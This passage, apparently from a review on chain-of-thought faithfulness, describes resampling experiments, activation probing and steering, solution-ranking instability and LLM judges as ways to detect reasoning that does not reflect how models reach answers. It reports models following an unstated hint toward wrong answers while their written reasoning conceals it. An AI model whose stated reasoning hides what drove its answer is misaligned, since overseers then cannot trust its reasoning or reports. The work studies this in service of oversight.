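### A hint the reasoning never mentions

Macar and colleagues also tested an influence that the model's written reasoning doesn't mention. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of responses giving that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one reasoning chain that ended with the hinted answer but did not mention the hint.

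Macar and colleagues then moved the opening of this chain into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations. They repeated this, adding one sentence each time, until they had transferred the whole chain. The share of continuations that ended with the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the change. They call this "nudged reasoning" and think the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

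Part of the rise would probably have occurred without the hint. When a chain ends with B, the model tends to answer B more often as it receives more of the chain. Bachmann and colleagues prove a version of this for chains that end with the right answer. Isolating the hint's contribution would require comparing these curves with those from chains that reached the same wrong answer without the hint.

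In the experiment, a model that had never seen the hint often followed the biased chain to the same answer, so the text carried at least part of the hint's influence.

These methods require an evaluator to cut a model's chain of thought and restart it, which is simple with a downloaded model but often impossible with a commercial service. They also use many tokens. Continuing a chain 128 times from each of 15 evenly spaced points, as Bachmann and colleagues did for some of their analyses, takes about 960 times as many tokens as the original chain. Continuing a 100-sentence chain 100 times from each sentence takes about 5,000 times as many.

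The results can also depend on what counts as a different sentence. Macar and colleagues treated a replacement as different if its similarity to the original was below the median. A stricter threshold could change both an idea's measured resilience and its apparent effect.

### Looking inside the model

Resampling shows how the text affects the answer, but one answer may already be more likely before the model writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this with five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded each model's internal activity at the last token before its reasoning and used that activity to predict the final answer.

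In 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the prediction had an AUROC above 0.9. It was weakest on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out the reasoning also improved accuracy most on this task, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer during the chain of thought.

Cox and colleagues then replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, no more than 20% of the answers changed. But when they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, more than half of the answers changed on one task for every model. So an answer that is predictable in advance can still depend on the content of the model's chain of thought.

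They also pushed the models' internal activity in the direction associated with the opposite answer. This often changed the answer, and the reasoning changed to fit it. In one case, the model supported its new answer by calling Lionel Messi a basketball player. Pushing equally hard in random directions had less effect, so disruption alone does not fully explain the changes.

This is the most direct evidence here about the reasoning process, but it doesn't prove that the answers were fixed before the models wrote their reasoning. Cox and colleagues applied the push at every token the model wrote, so it could have altered the reasoning along the way. The models were also small, and the same push rarely changed the answers of a model trained specifically to reason.

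### Ranking solutions when every answer agrees

Few evaluators can inspect a model's internal activity, and when all the samples agree, comparing answers doesn't show whether the reasoning is stable. Agreement may also become more common when models reason. Althoubi counted 522 different answers to one set of mathematics problems with reasoning switched off and 339 with it on.

Chaudhury and colleagues' method, called structural uncertainty, has the model judge its own solutions. It works as follows:

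1. The model writes five solutions to one problem.
2. A program picks four random pairs that link all five solutions, and the model chooses the better solution in each pair.
3. A statistical model uses these choices to estimate the strength of every solution, then turns the strengths into shares that add up to one.
4. The program repeats the comparisons four more times with new random pairs.

The main measure is how much the shares change between rounds:

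instability = entropy of the average shares − average entropy of each round's shares

Suppose two solutions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in one round and 0.1 and 0.9 in the next. Their average shares are equal, so the entropy of the average is 1 bit. Each round has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The instability is the difference, 0.53 bits. If each solution had a share of 0.5 in both rounds, the instability would be zero, because the answers would be split the same way each time.

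The instability was 0.035 for the sum that Claude wrongly answered with −99,999 in all five samples, and 0.001 for a similar sum that it got right every time. On the first sum, Claude preferred one solution to another for its clarity in some rounds and then reversed the choice, again citing clarity.

The method failed to flag a unanimous answer that was marked wrong on HotpotQA, a test in which models answer questions from supplied documents. The question asked where a singing group had formed, and the answer key gave Indiana University. All five samples identified the group but stated that the documents didn't name the university. The five solutions were nearly identical, so Claude had little reason to prefer one to another, and the instability was below 0.001. Declining to answer was reasonable with those documents, so the fault is arguably in the test and not in Claude's reasoning.

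Chaudhury and colleagues also tested five models on eight benchmarks. They counted a question as unreliable if any of its five sampled answers was wrong. When the answers differ, at least one is wrong, so their entropy already identifies those questions. Any improvement in AUROC over entropy has to come from separating unanimous wrong answers from unanimous right ones.

On the mathematics test MATH-500, adding instability to answer entropy raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04 for each of the five models. But on HotpotQA, adding structural uncertainty worsened the results for the two strongest models. Replacing the models' preferences with random choices on a set of arithmetic problems lowered the average AUROC of instability from 0.81 to 0.57, so the preferences contain information.

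Structural uncertainty therefore detects some unanimous errors on mathematics problems. But it measures whether a model ranks its written solutions consistently, and a model could do so even if it reached its answer by a method those solutions don't describe.

### Can a committee read the reasoning?

Several judges can also read each chain of thought and look for faults, though most of the available evidence comes from single judges. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could find answers that didn't fit the reasoning before them. The test used 60 transcripts from a safety evaluation, many of which Santano had edited to introduce a specific mismatch.

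Opus 4.6 found 71% of the problems, and 96% of the problems it flagged were real. It missed all five transcripts in which the reasoning argued in incompatible directions, one of the faults an evaluator would most want to catch. The results may also overstate its accuracy as a judge, because Santano repeatedly revised the method and tried other models before choosing it.

On unedited transcripts from three other models, Opus 4.6 flagged between 0% and 26% of the answers, depending on the model and the test. The rate was highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about how AI systems are trained. Google provides only a summary of that model's reasoning, so some of the apparent gaps could come from the summary. Santano left out GPT-5.4 because it returned no visible reasoning at the settings used.

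Asking one judge repeatedly can still leave errors undetected. *FACT-E* (2026) includes a score based on asking a model many times whether a chain of thought is good enough to reach the right answer. The score does not check the individual steps, and a judge that misses the false subtraction in the $15 example every time will keep approving the reasoning.

A committee would help if its members overlooked different faults. None of these studies tests whether they do, and they may not, because members of other committees have made correlated errors. Shukla and colleagues plan to use judges from different model families than the model under test, which should reduce favoritism but may not prevent shared mistakes.

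Even if judges make independent errors, they all read the same text. Santano distinguishes between consistency, which is whether an answer follows from the written reasoning, and faithfulness, which is whether that reasoning reflects how the model reached the answer. A committee can check consistency by reading the text. In Macar and colleagues' experiment, a committee might notice a weak argument for option B, but it couldn't tell from the written reasoning that a professor's opinion had prompted that argument.

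Evaluators could test how well a committee can infer causes by giving it reasoning chains in which resampling has already identified the most influential sentences. If the judges pick out those sentences much more often than chance, having them read a chain could replace sampling thousands of continuations and use less compute.
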